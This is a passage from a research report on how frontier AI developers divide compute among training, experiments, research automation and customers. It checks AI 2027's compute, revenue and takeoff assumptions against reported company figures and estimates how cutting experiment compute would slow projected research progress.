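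*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many large models developers will train, reports that GATE allocates about 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 2025, although GATE might seem likely to favour deployment. Dean allocates 40% to training runs. The forecast suggests that GATE may count experiments as training, but this explains very little of the difference, since Dean allocates only 4% or 5% to experiments in those years. Adding synthetic data, experiments and research automation to his training share would raise it only to 65% to 68% (calculated here).

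The planner in GATE has no competitors, so it can put off serving people until the AI is better. A company that did this might lose its customers to a rival. The planner also counts everyone's gains from better AI, not only those a company could charge for. GATE is therefore weak evidence about how companies will behave, and it doesn't support the idea that maximising AI's economic value means giving most compute to deployment today.

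### The case for taking chips from customers

People who expect a race for better AI to push customers aside also argue that customers tend to go where the best models are, so a company that puts research first may lose some of them now and win them back later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. He reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

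Research can also benefit the whole company. If it doubles software efficiency, every chip does twice as much useful work, including the chips that serve customers. In AI 2027, the best model speeds up OpenBrain's research so much that the company would rather hold the model back than sell access to competitors.

Timing strengthens this case. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a large part of this year's revenue pays for chips that arrive next year or later. In AI 2027, research speeds up from four times its normal pace to 50 times between March and September. An acceleration that fast would be over before extra revenue could bring in many more chips, while chips taken from customers could run experiments almost immediately.

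A rich company could also afford to lose revenue for a while. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay the $103 billion average yearly cost of its largest compute deals for about 15 months (calculated here), not counting salaries and other costs. A company that expected to automate its research and pull far ahead within a year might reasonably take that risk, but one that expected this to take three years would need revenue from its customers.

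### Revenue per chip in AI 2027

Dean forecasts OpenBrain's revenue as well as its compute, so his budget can be checked against his own figures. The calculation is

revenue per H100e = annual revenue ÷ (average H100e × share for external deployment).

For 2026, this is $45 billion ÷ (4 million × 28%), or about $40,000. For 2027, the four quarterly shares give customers 1.4, 1.71, 2.16 and 1.95 million H100e, an average of 1.8 million. Dividing $140 billion by that average gives about $78,000. The first four rows of the table are Dean's figures, except the average compute and the customers' share for 2027, which are calculated here from his quarterly numbers. The last three rows are also calculated here.

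| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10.75 million |
| Share for customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| H100e serving customers | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 1.8 million |
| Revenue per H100e serving customers | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |
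| Revenue per dollar of compute serving customers | $2.00 | $2.90 | $4.00 | $8.30 |

Revenue per chip serving customers falls slightly until 2026. It then almost doubles by 2027, because revenue triples while the number of these chips grows by only about 60%. Dean nevertheless says the number of these chips grows roughly in proportion to revenue.

OpenBrain's budget depends on this jump in revenue per serving chip. If each serving chip still earned $40,000 in 2027, OpenBrain's revenue would be about $73 billion, well short of its $100 billion compute bill. To reach $140 billion, it would have to use about a third of its compute to serve customers instead of a sixth (calculated here).

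Dean's supplement also contains a slower revenue path. He mentions a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026 and cites a projection by the forecasting company FutureSearch that OpenBrain could reach $100 billion in mid-2027. If both are annual rates and growth is steady, revenue for 2027 would be about $108 billion, and revenue per serving chip would be about $60,000 (calculated here). Revenue per chip would still be 50% higher than a year earlier.

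A chip's revenue is the amount of work it does for customers times the price of that work. Better software and smaller models can increase the work, but only if customers want that much more of it, and competition tends to push the price down. If each chip did five times as much work in 2027, OpenBrain could cut its prices by about 60% and still reach $78,000 (calculated here). If prices fell as fast as efficiency improved, revenue per chip would stay flat. OpenBrain therefore needs to keep some of the efficiency gains, which it could do if its models were clearly better than its rivals' or if the whole industry were short of chips. It could also sell more valuable work, as Dean expects, with companies paying for AI that can replace a remote worker.

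Anthropic's accounts suggest such a jump is possible. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, plus at most an estimated $640 million on free users. That is at least $5.40 for each dollar of serving costs, compared with about $1 a year earlier (calculated here from Tom's Hardware's figures). This ratio is already above Dean's $4 for 2026 and would have to rise by about another half to match his figure for 2027.

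Anthropic may not be able to repeat the first increase. Its serving costs were low partly because it was short of compute and couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. Its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task to customers by about 40%, and the company said its recent price cuts preserved its margins. Customers are getting much of the gain from better software. If that continues, Anthropic's revenue will grow mainly with the number of chips it uses to serve them.

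These figures also allow a rough estimate of the revenue OpenBrain gives up by favouring research. In the last quarter of 2027 it moves about 210,000 H100e away from customers. At $78,000 a year each, they would have earned about $4 billion in that quarter, less than a tenth of the $45 billion Dean expects it to spend on compute. But if customers had kept their 2026 share of 28%, they would have another 2.25 million H100e, which at the same rate would earn about $44 billion in the quarter, almost enough to pay the whole compute bill (calculated here). The real loss would be smaller, because OpenBrain would probably have to lower its prices to sell that much more.

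### The 2026 forecast and reported revenue

Dean's $45 billion is the revenue he expects the leading company to earn over the whole of 2026. Many figures that companies and newspapers report are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a company growing quickly, a run rate can be far above what it has earned. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion. Its revenue for the first quarter was about $4.7 billion, equivalent to $19 billion a year (calculated here).

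| | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Revenue earned in the year |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Revenue earned, from the S-1 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Revenue earned, equivalent to $46 billion a year |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Revenue reported by Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Run rate |
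| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Run rate, from unnamed sources |

Anthropic left its third-quarter revenue blank in the October filing, so the $16.8 billion comes from Bloomberg, which Mowshowitz cites. If that figure is right, Anthropic had earned about $33 billion by the end of September and would need $12 billion in the last quarter to reach Dean's forecast, less than it earned in the third. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and may have updated its other figures too.

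The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. In late September, Axios reported the run rate of nearly $70 billion, only about seven weeks after the earlier figure of over $40 billion came out. OpenAI probably didn't grow that fast, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither shows what OpenAI will earn in 2026.

Dean's revenue forecast for 2026 therefore looks about right, and possibly low. But he made it for one leading company, and two may reach it. OpenBrain would find it harder to neglect its customers in 2027, because they would have a strong alternative. The two leading companies are also spending at a similar scale on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that it is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

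### Demand for tokens is outgrowing supply

A chip shortage affects both sides of the argument, because it makes serving customers more profitable and research chips harder to get. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold each year while the world's capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple every year.

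Epoch AI estimated supply by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's latest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only about 500 million with the 128,000-token prompts that a long coding session can involve.

Epoch AI used several proxies for demand. Google's token traffic and an estimate of all providers' traffic had both grown about tenfold in a year. The chips could handle the total, around 5 billion tokens a second including prompts, if the prompts were short or medium in length. Demand from coding agents would be harder to meet. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Most of that range is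 more than the chips could produce with the longest prompts.

Epoch AI stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. Token counts don't show how large the models are, and much of the growth could come from small models that are cheap to run. The estimates also leave out software improvements, which lower the cost of a given task but create new uses for AI. Epoch AI later found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which suggests that supply is growing somewhat faster than it first estimated, though still less than half as fast as demand.

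Other evidence points to a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though big cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March.

A shortage raises the prices customers pay, which supports the high revenue per chip that AI 2027 needs. It also means a company gives up more revenue when it moves a chip to research. But the company can drop free users, discounted plans and its least profitable products first, and the chips serving them may earn far less than $40,000 a year. It can therefore cut customers' share of compute a little without losing much revenue, and each further cut loses more.

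### How developers ration their chips

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its S-1, and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing doesn't disclose how the company divides compute among training, research and customers. Anthropic's statements show more about which users are affected when compute is short. In April, it acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability and performance for its free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours, and announced a deal with Amazon for nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. When demand exceeds its capacity, the company also buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price, according to the S-1.

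Anthropic therefore rationed service to customers and paid extra to serve them. It may also have cut research, but the public statements don't show whether it did. They do suggest that the company regards unserved customers as a serious problem.

OpenAI has also turned business away. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that it isn't pursuing every opportunity because it doesn't have enough compute, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, which adds that OpenAI recently scrapped its video-generation model. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has nonetheless promoted its lead in compute to investors, and he argues that Anthropic will probably suffer for underestimating how fast demand would grow. Investors seem to have heard the argument that Erdil and Barnett's readers would make, that a company which can't serve its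 customers will lose ground.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has been more explicit about dividing its chips. It says in its S-1 (quoted in Willison 2026) that it can support its own AI products, such as the Grok 5 model it was training at its Colossus II data centre, while renting "select compute capacity" to others. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic wanted the original Colossus to improve service for its users, and the site's mix of different chips had made it a poor fit for training Grok.

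SpaceX thus kept much of its newer compute for training and earned money from chips that were less useful for training. The choice would be harder for a developer whose chips all suited both training and serving customers. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then use the chips for its own research while Anthropic looked for other chips to serve its customers.

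## What developers are known to spend compute on

Outsiders have to infer how leading AI developers divide their chips, using financial documents seen by journalists, share prospectuses, and estimates of what each training run cost. This evidence roughly supports AI 2027's split between research and customers in 2024, but it fits Dean's division of research compute much less well.

### OpenAI in 2024

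Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. About a tenth of the research and development spending, roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

The Information and The New York Times reported the totals from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full research bill for 2024 at $2 billion. It added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

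The assumption about how OpenAI spread the cost in its accounts has little effect on the broad split. Research and development takes 69% of the total if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all, 74% if it spread it over two years and 80% over four (calculated here). The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. But OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and lost a lot of money, which fits a compute bill of more than $6 billion.

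The inference figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this cost Microsoft less than OpenAI spent running models for its own customers. If it had cost the same, customers would account for 42% of the combined compute instead of 26% (calculated here). But OpenAI couldn't have moved those chips to research, because Microsoft controlled them.

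Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs one model at a time. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, because a model usually comes out some months after its training. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total for all the models. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, still only a quarter of research and development compute (both calculated here).

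### MiniMax and Z.ai

Until 2026, this estimate for one company in one year was the only one of its kind. Then two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the cost of training the models each company had released.

| | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
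|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

As with OpenAI, they matched each period of spending to models released about a quarter later. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range, and converted it to dollars. They repeated the conversion 50,000 times with different values for chip utilisation and rental prices.

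Denain and Wu say all three percentages have wide error bars. The largest uncertainty for MiniMax is its video model Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost $5 million to $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. They consider this figure too low because they couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the company's research spending. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, final runs would make up about 48% of MiniMax's research compute (calculated here), so most of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

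Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because the company reported only the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers, which leaves out servers it owns or leases.

A company behind the leaders should be able to copy what works, spend less on experiments, and devote a larger share of its compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from so few companies. If the pattern is real, the share a leading developer like OpenBrain spends on final runs should be closer to OpenAI's 10% than to MiniMax's 23%.

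These are shares of spending, and final runs get more calculations out of each dollar. If final runs reached 25% utilisation and all other research 10%, the 10% that OpenAI spent on final runs would buy 22% of its calculations, and MiniMax's 23% would buy 42% (calculated here). This correction doesn't apply to a comparison with AI 2027, because Dean's percentages are shares of chips, and rental spending follows chip time fairly closely.

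### Where AI 2027's 2024 column differs

OpenAI's categories, as the press reported them, look a lot like Dean's. The middle column uses Epoch AI's two-year assumption, and both columns show shares of all compute.

| | OpenAI's reported spending | AI 2027, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 44% | 40% |
| Other research | 29% | 25% (synthetic data 20%, experiments 4%, research automation 1%) |
| Customers | 26% | 33% |
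| Monitoring | Not listed | 2% |

Research and training together take 74% in one column and 65% in Dean's, which is close given how uncertain the figures are. Dean's 40% for training is also close to the share represented by the $3 billion that OpenAI called training compute, but only about $500 million of that seems to have gone to final runs. Dean assigns 40 of his 65 research points to training runs and 4 to experiments, while Epoch AI estimates that about nine-tenths of research compute went to something other than final runs.

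Part of the difference comes from what Epoch AI and Dean each count. Epoch AI leaves out models that OpenAI trained but never released, failed runs, trials at increasing scale, and late-2024 work on models released after March 2025. Dean's line for training runs could include any of these.

Converting the figures to chips gives a rough way to separate real disagreement from differences in definition. At the middle of Epoch AI's price range, $500 million rents an average of about 27,000 H100s for a year, or 11% of the 250,000 that Dean attributes to OpenAI. His 40% is 100,000 H100s, about 73,000 more.

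- About 46,000 of these chips belong to no run that Dean describes. Unreleased models and scaling trials are the most natural explanation, so this part of the gap, about 18 percentage points, is probably a matter of definition.
- The other 27,000 or so, about 11 points, arise because the runs that he does describe are larger than Epoch AI's estimates. This is a real disagreement.

More than half of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning. Dean assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for two and a half months on it in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that each of OpenAI's reasoning models took only 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying GPT-4o models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training until around September 2024. Some of the reinforcement learning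 compute in Dean's estimate may have gone to trials that never led to a release, so definitions could explain more than three-fifths of the gap.

The definitions matter most for experiments. Dean says his 4% covers both small and large training experiments. That share rises to about 22% if the unexplained 46,000 chips ran scaling trials and those count as experiments. It could be even higher on Epoch AI's figures. Subtracting final runs, Dean's 20% for synthetic data and his 1% for research automation leaves over 40% of OpenAI's compute for experiments and unreleased models (calculated here). On that broad definition, OpenAI may already have passed in 2024 the 35% that OpenBrain reaches at the end of 2027.

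OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 also suggests that it used a lot of compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model faster through post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could in the time it had, and that going further would have required training data it didn't have or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run.

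Dean had expected much larger final runs. In his forecast, a model called Agent-0 trains from October 2024 to May 2025 on 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times as much as GPT-4 by his own figures. Epoch AI found that most leading models up to September 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used more, but still far less than Agent-0. Developers were buying chips about as fast as Dean expected but using fewer of them for any single model than he had forecast.

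### Research and customers since 2024

Newer figures show that the split between research and customers can change a lot in a year. The developers' percentages below are calculated here from each source's dollar figures, except OpenAI's for 2025. The AI 2027 rows add up the chip shares Dean gives. Anthropic's customer share includes the cost of free users.

| | Period | Research and training | Customers |
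|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |
| AI 2027 | 2025 | 68% | 30% |
| AI 2027 | 2026 | 70% | 28% |

The OpenAI figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which relies on reported spending. It is consistent with the earlier projection of $9 billion for research, which would be about 55% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. Dean expected customers' share to fall slightly between 2024 and 2025, but at OpenAI it seems to have almost doubled.

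Anthropic's half-year compute bill almost quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3 times, so its share of the bill fell. The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article used the cost of serving paying customers as an upper bound on their compute, added an upper estimate for free users, and counted the rest as training, research and internal use.

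This puts Anthropic close to Dean's 28% for 2026, though not necessarily for the reason he expected, a growing preference for internal work. Its revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers a little more than doubled, and it had ordered much of its compute 12 to 18 months earlier. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending includes a press-based estimate for all of 2025 of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, or 60% and 40%, which fits a gradual shift during the year.

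Anthropic and OpenAI also count customer compute differently. Anthropic's customer share includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI's figures leave out the equivalent chips at Microsoft, and including them would make its customer share even larger.

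The split depends heavily on the business, as the Chinese developers show. Z.ai had little revenue and spent almost nothing on serving models, so its 95% figure is a poor guide to the split at a company with a billion users.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warns that its information "is not complete and may be changed". The first-half figures should be fairly firm because they cover a finished period. The estimates for free users and internal use are less firm because Tom's Hardware made them itself.

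### Total spending and shares of the world's compute

Dean's forecast of how many chips the leading company would have was very accurate. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's year-end compute from the electrical power the company says it uses. Assuming steady growth between these dates gives an average for each year to compare with Dean's forecast.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's average for the leading company (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
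| OpenAI's average (H100e, calculated here) | 210,000 | 900,000 | 3.8 million, if compute quadruples again |
| Dean's compute spending | $5.4 billion to $6 billion | $12.5 billion to $16 billion | $30 billion to $40 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | About $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic's compute spending | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion to $7.3 billion | $8.95 billion in the first half |

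Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony. The higher Anthropic figure for 2025 comes from the Wall Street Journal's reading of the prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, and the lower one comes from earlier press reports.

Dean gives two spending figures for each year, and OpenAI spent more than either. Its chips apparently cost more than he expected, at about $18,000 for a year's use of one H100e in 2025, against $12,500 in his budget. For 2026, the cost would be about $13,000, against $7,500 in his budget (calculated here). Some of OpenAI's bill may cover other things, such as storage, but a developer that pays more for each chip has more reason to keep its paying customers.

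Leaked accounts support the total for 2025. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited statement shows costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, the company's largest supplier of compute. The journalist Ed Zitron published the figures, and the Financial Times verified them.

OpenAI's share of the world's compute is also close to the forecast. At the end of 2025 it had about 1.7 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 million to 2.19 million), which is about 9% of the 20 million sold (calculated here). Dean's table also gives the leading company 9% for the period from July 2025 to February 2026, with 18 million H100e in the world. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share, 10% to 15%, is higher because it counts only working chips, of which there were probably 12 to 16 million.

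OpenAI had at most a narrow lead. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with an interval from 1 million to 2.5 million. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceX's AI division about 615,000.

The forecast for the end of 2027 is harder to check, but it is consistent with the trend. Dean expects OpenAI to have 20% of the world's compute by then and Anthropic 11%, for a total of 31%. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two companies' compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. At that rate, their share of working chips would rise from 15–20% at the end of 2025 to 27–35% two years later (calculated here). OpenAI internally forecasts data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Dean's figure is 10. Epoch AI cautions that companies can't outgrow the world indefinitely, because once they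 use most of the chips, their compute can't grow faster than total production.

### Running AI researchers

Dean assigns 4% of the leading company's compute in 2026 to research automation. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data to check this against. OpenAI's September report, described earlier, gives how much work agents do per person and the dollar value of a typical researcher's use. Converting those figures into a share of compute requires further assumptions.

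For OpenAI, 4% of the planned $50 billion would be $2 billion. At $600 a day and 250 working days a year, the company would need about 13,000 researchers to use that much (calculated here). The $600 is a customer price, which is probably more than the chips cost OpenAI, so the true share would be lower. But it is also the median researcher's use, and a few people running many agents could make the average several times higher.

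Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year was $8.95 billion. Four percent of that is about $360 million, or about $540 per working day for each of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so the same use would be worth around $3,700 a day at customer prices, six times what the median OpenAI researcher uses (all calculated here). Anthropic's staff would have to be unusually heavy users for their use to reach 4% of the bill.

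Anthropic reportedly runs about 30,000 agents at once internally. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, each copy of the AI researcher uses about 1.3 H100e. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need about 40,000 H100e, a little over 3% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of its compute now (calculated here). Real agents may need much less, because they spend part of their time waiting for code to run, and smaller models serve many requests on each chip.

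These estimates all suggest that the share was below 4% for at least part of 2026. Dean's figure could still be a reasonable forecast, since OpenAI's share of research compute for coding models had grown 100-fold in the six months to July. With growth like that, the share could be well above 4% in December even if the average for the year was well below it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Synthetic data is the largest part of Dean's research budget for which there is no public evidence. He gives it 20% of compute from 2024 to 2026, more than experiments and research automation combined. A company could record this compute as training, because it produces training data, or as research. Epoch AI points out that the same problem affects single models. If a large model generates the data used to train a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the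 larger model's.

Anthropic reports compute for training, experiments and internal use of Claude as part of one research expense. Its filing therefore can't show whether experiments take 5% or 40% of its chips, or how much goes to running agents.

Compute spending is even harder to break down for Google and Meta. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside companies' own AI work and the Gemini models Google sells to businesses. The other half goes to Google DeepMind and to older uses, such as choosing which videos to recommend. Meta also divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that select posts and adverts. Neither company publishes the split between its AI lab and these other uses, which is why Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is so wide.

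OpenAI may also publish accounts, but Hindustan Times reports that it has put off its stock market listing until next year. Its prospectus would probably give its total compute bill and the cost of serving customers, as Anthropic's does. Denain and Wu could work out the share spent on final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies publish most of their models, which lets outsiders estimate the compute used to train each one. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the size of their training runs secret, so even a detailed prospectus would leave out the figures for final runs that this calculation needs.

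## How far the scenarios move when the shares change

Changing the percentages in Dean's budget wouldn't change the speed of progress in AI 2027, because the scenario's team estimated that speed separately. In Dean's figures, AI makes AI research 4 times faster in the first quarter of 2027, then 10, then 50, and 2,000 times faster in the last quarter, but he gives no formula linking these multipliers to the chips. They are based on AI 2027's takeoff forecast, which is a separate supplement from its compute forecast.

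To test how much the shares matter, a forecaster has to borrow a rule for how research responds to compute. A small survey in the takeoff forecast provides one, and Forethought's equations provide two more.

### Where AI 2027's speeds come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate the time from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, assuming that training compute doesn't grow. For each stage, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI, then run a simulation in which AI speeds up the work by a multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it on the same compute. Their median for the whole period is about a year.

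| Milestone | Date in AI 2027 | Multiplier | Where the multiplier comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | Guesses about the ways fast, cheap coding helps research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | Surveys of AI researchers, plus judgement |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | The previous figure, times 10 for better choice of experiments |
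| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | The previous figure, times 8, by judgement |

Dean labels his multipliers as quarterly averages. But the scenario reaches 250 only in November and 2,000 in December, so his 2,000 looks more like the year-end level.

The superhuman coder writes code perhaps 100 times as fast as a company's human staff, but research speeds up only fivefold because teams still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. The largest factor in the estimate, 1.5 to 3, comes from moving the same experiment chips between projects. Today, giving a company's best team all the compute instead of a fifth of it might make that team only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast. Smaller experiments, less waste and better experimental design add further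 factors, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

Compute per researcher enters the calculation once, in one of their three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher:

- Every researcher works 30 times as fast on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 30 × 22% is about 7.
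- Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by another 3.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- The loss of diversity multiplies it by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95.

The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. A separate survey gave 24. A third method, a list of individual speed-ups, gave 417, which was judged too high. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 build on the chosen estimate of 25.

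Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its compute, with 30 agents for each human researcher. They chose 5% because it is close to Dean's share for research automation. They use no other number from his budget, so every multiplier would be the same if he had set the experiment share at 18% instead of 35%.

### What researchers said about losing compute

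The 22% comes from an informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers about how much slower their overall research would be with 10% of their current compute. The median of six answers was 0.6 times the current speed. One person gave two of the six answers because they expected theoretical work not to slow down and empirical work to go half as fast. The answers ranged from a fifth of the current speed to no change.

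If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power, the median answer implies an exponent of 0.22, since 0.1^0.22 is about 0.6. Doubling compute would then speed up research by only 17%. The full range of answers implies exponents from 0 to 0.7 (all calculated here).

Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the median answer with a harsher guess, that a tenfold cut in compute would leave researchers at leading companies at 40% of their current speed, a 60% slowdown. They reasoned that these researchers depend more on compute than the people they had polled. Their guess implies an exponent of about 0.40. Davidson and Houlden describe the poll as showing a 40% slowdown, but the 21-fold speed-up they quote from AI 2027 matches 7 × 3, which uses the 60% guess.

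The extrapolation from a tenfold to a thirtyfold cut also contains a small error. The formula in Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnote gives 26%, not the 22% they print, so the 7 should be almost 8. Their adjustment of the poll matters more. With the poll's unadjusted median answer, the thirtyfold cut would leave researchers at 47% of their speed, the 7 would become 14, and the final estimate would rise from 26 to over 50 (calculated here).

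The researchers expected to gain less from extra compute than they would lose from a cut. Their median estimate of the speed-up from ten times as much compute was 1.18 times. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median was towards the high end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times. These answers imply exponents between 0.07 and 0.3 (calculated here), so a company that added chips to its experiments might gain less than the exponent of 0.22 suggests.

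### If customers keep 30%

OpenBrain serves customers with 13% of its compute in the last quarter of 2027. If that share were 30%, the figure Dean gave for 2025, and the extra 17 percentage points all came from experiments, the experiment share would fall from 35% to 18%, or from 5.25 million H100e to 2.7 million. Research would then run at (18 ÷ 35)^e times its previous speed, where e is the exponent on experiment compute.

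The table shows results for five exponents. The last column shows how long Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of 13 months (March 2027 to April 2028) would become if research ran at the slower speed throughout. All the results are this report's own calculations.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Effect on the pace of research | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, median answer | 0.22 | 14% slower | 15 months |
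| Forethought's main equations | 0.30 | 18% slower | 16 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure | 0.40 | 23% slower | 17 months |
| Forethought's simpler form | 0.50 | 28% slower | 18 months |
| Experiments alone set the pace | 1 | 49% slower | 25 months |

Most of these delays are short because cutting experiments slows research less than proportionally. The delay also doesn't compound in Forethought's model. Davidson and Houlden report that doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its peak. A permanently smaller pool of experiment chips has the opposite effect. It lengthens the timetable but doesn't change whether each doubling of software takes less time than the one before.

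Their headline probabilities therefore change only slightly. Interpolating between their results suggests that an 18% slowdown would lower the 57% chance of three years' progress in one year to about 54%, and a 28% slowdown to about 52%. Their 18% chance of ten years' progress in one year would fall by one or two points (calculated here).

If thinking and experiments are complements, the same cut in experiments reduces research output by a larger share as AI researchers get better. Under the formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the reduction is 29% with today's amount of thinking, 41% with 900 times as much and 46% with 100,000 times as much (calculated here). The cut would therefore slow OpenBrain's research most when its researchers became superhuman.

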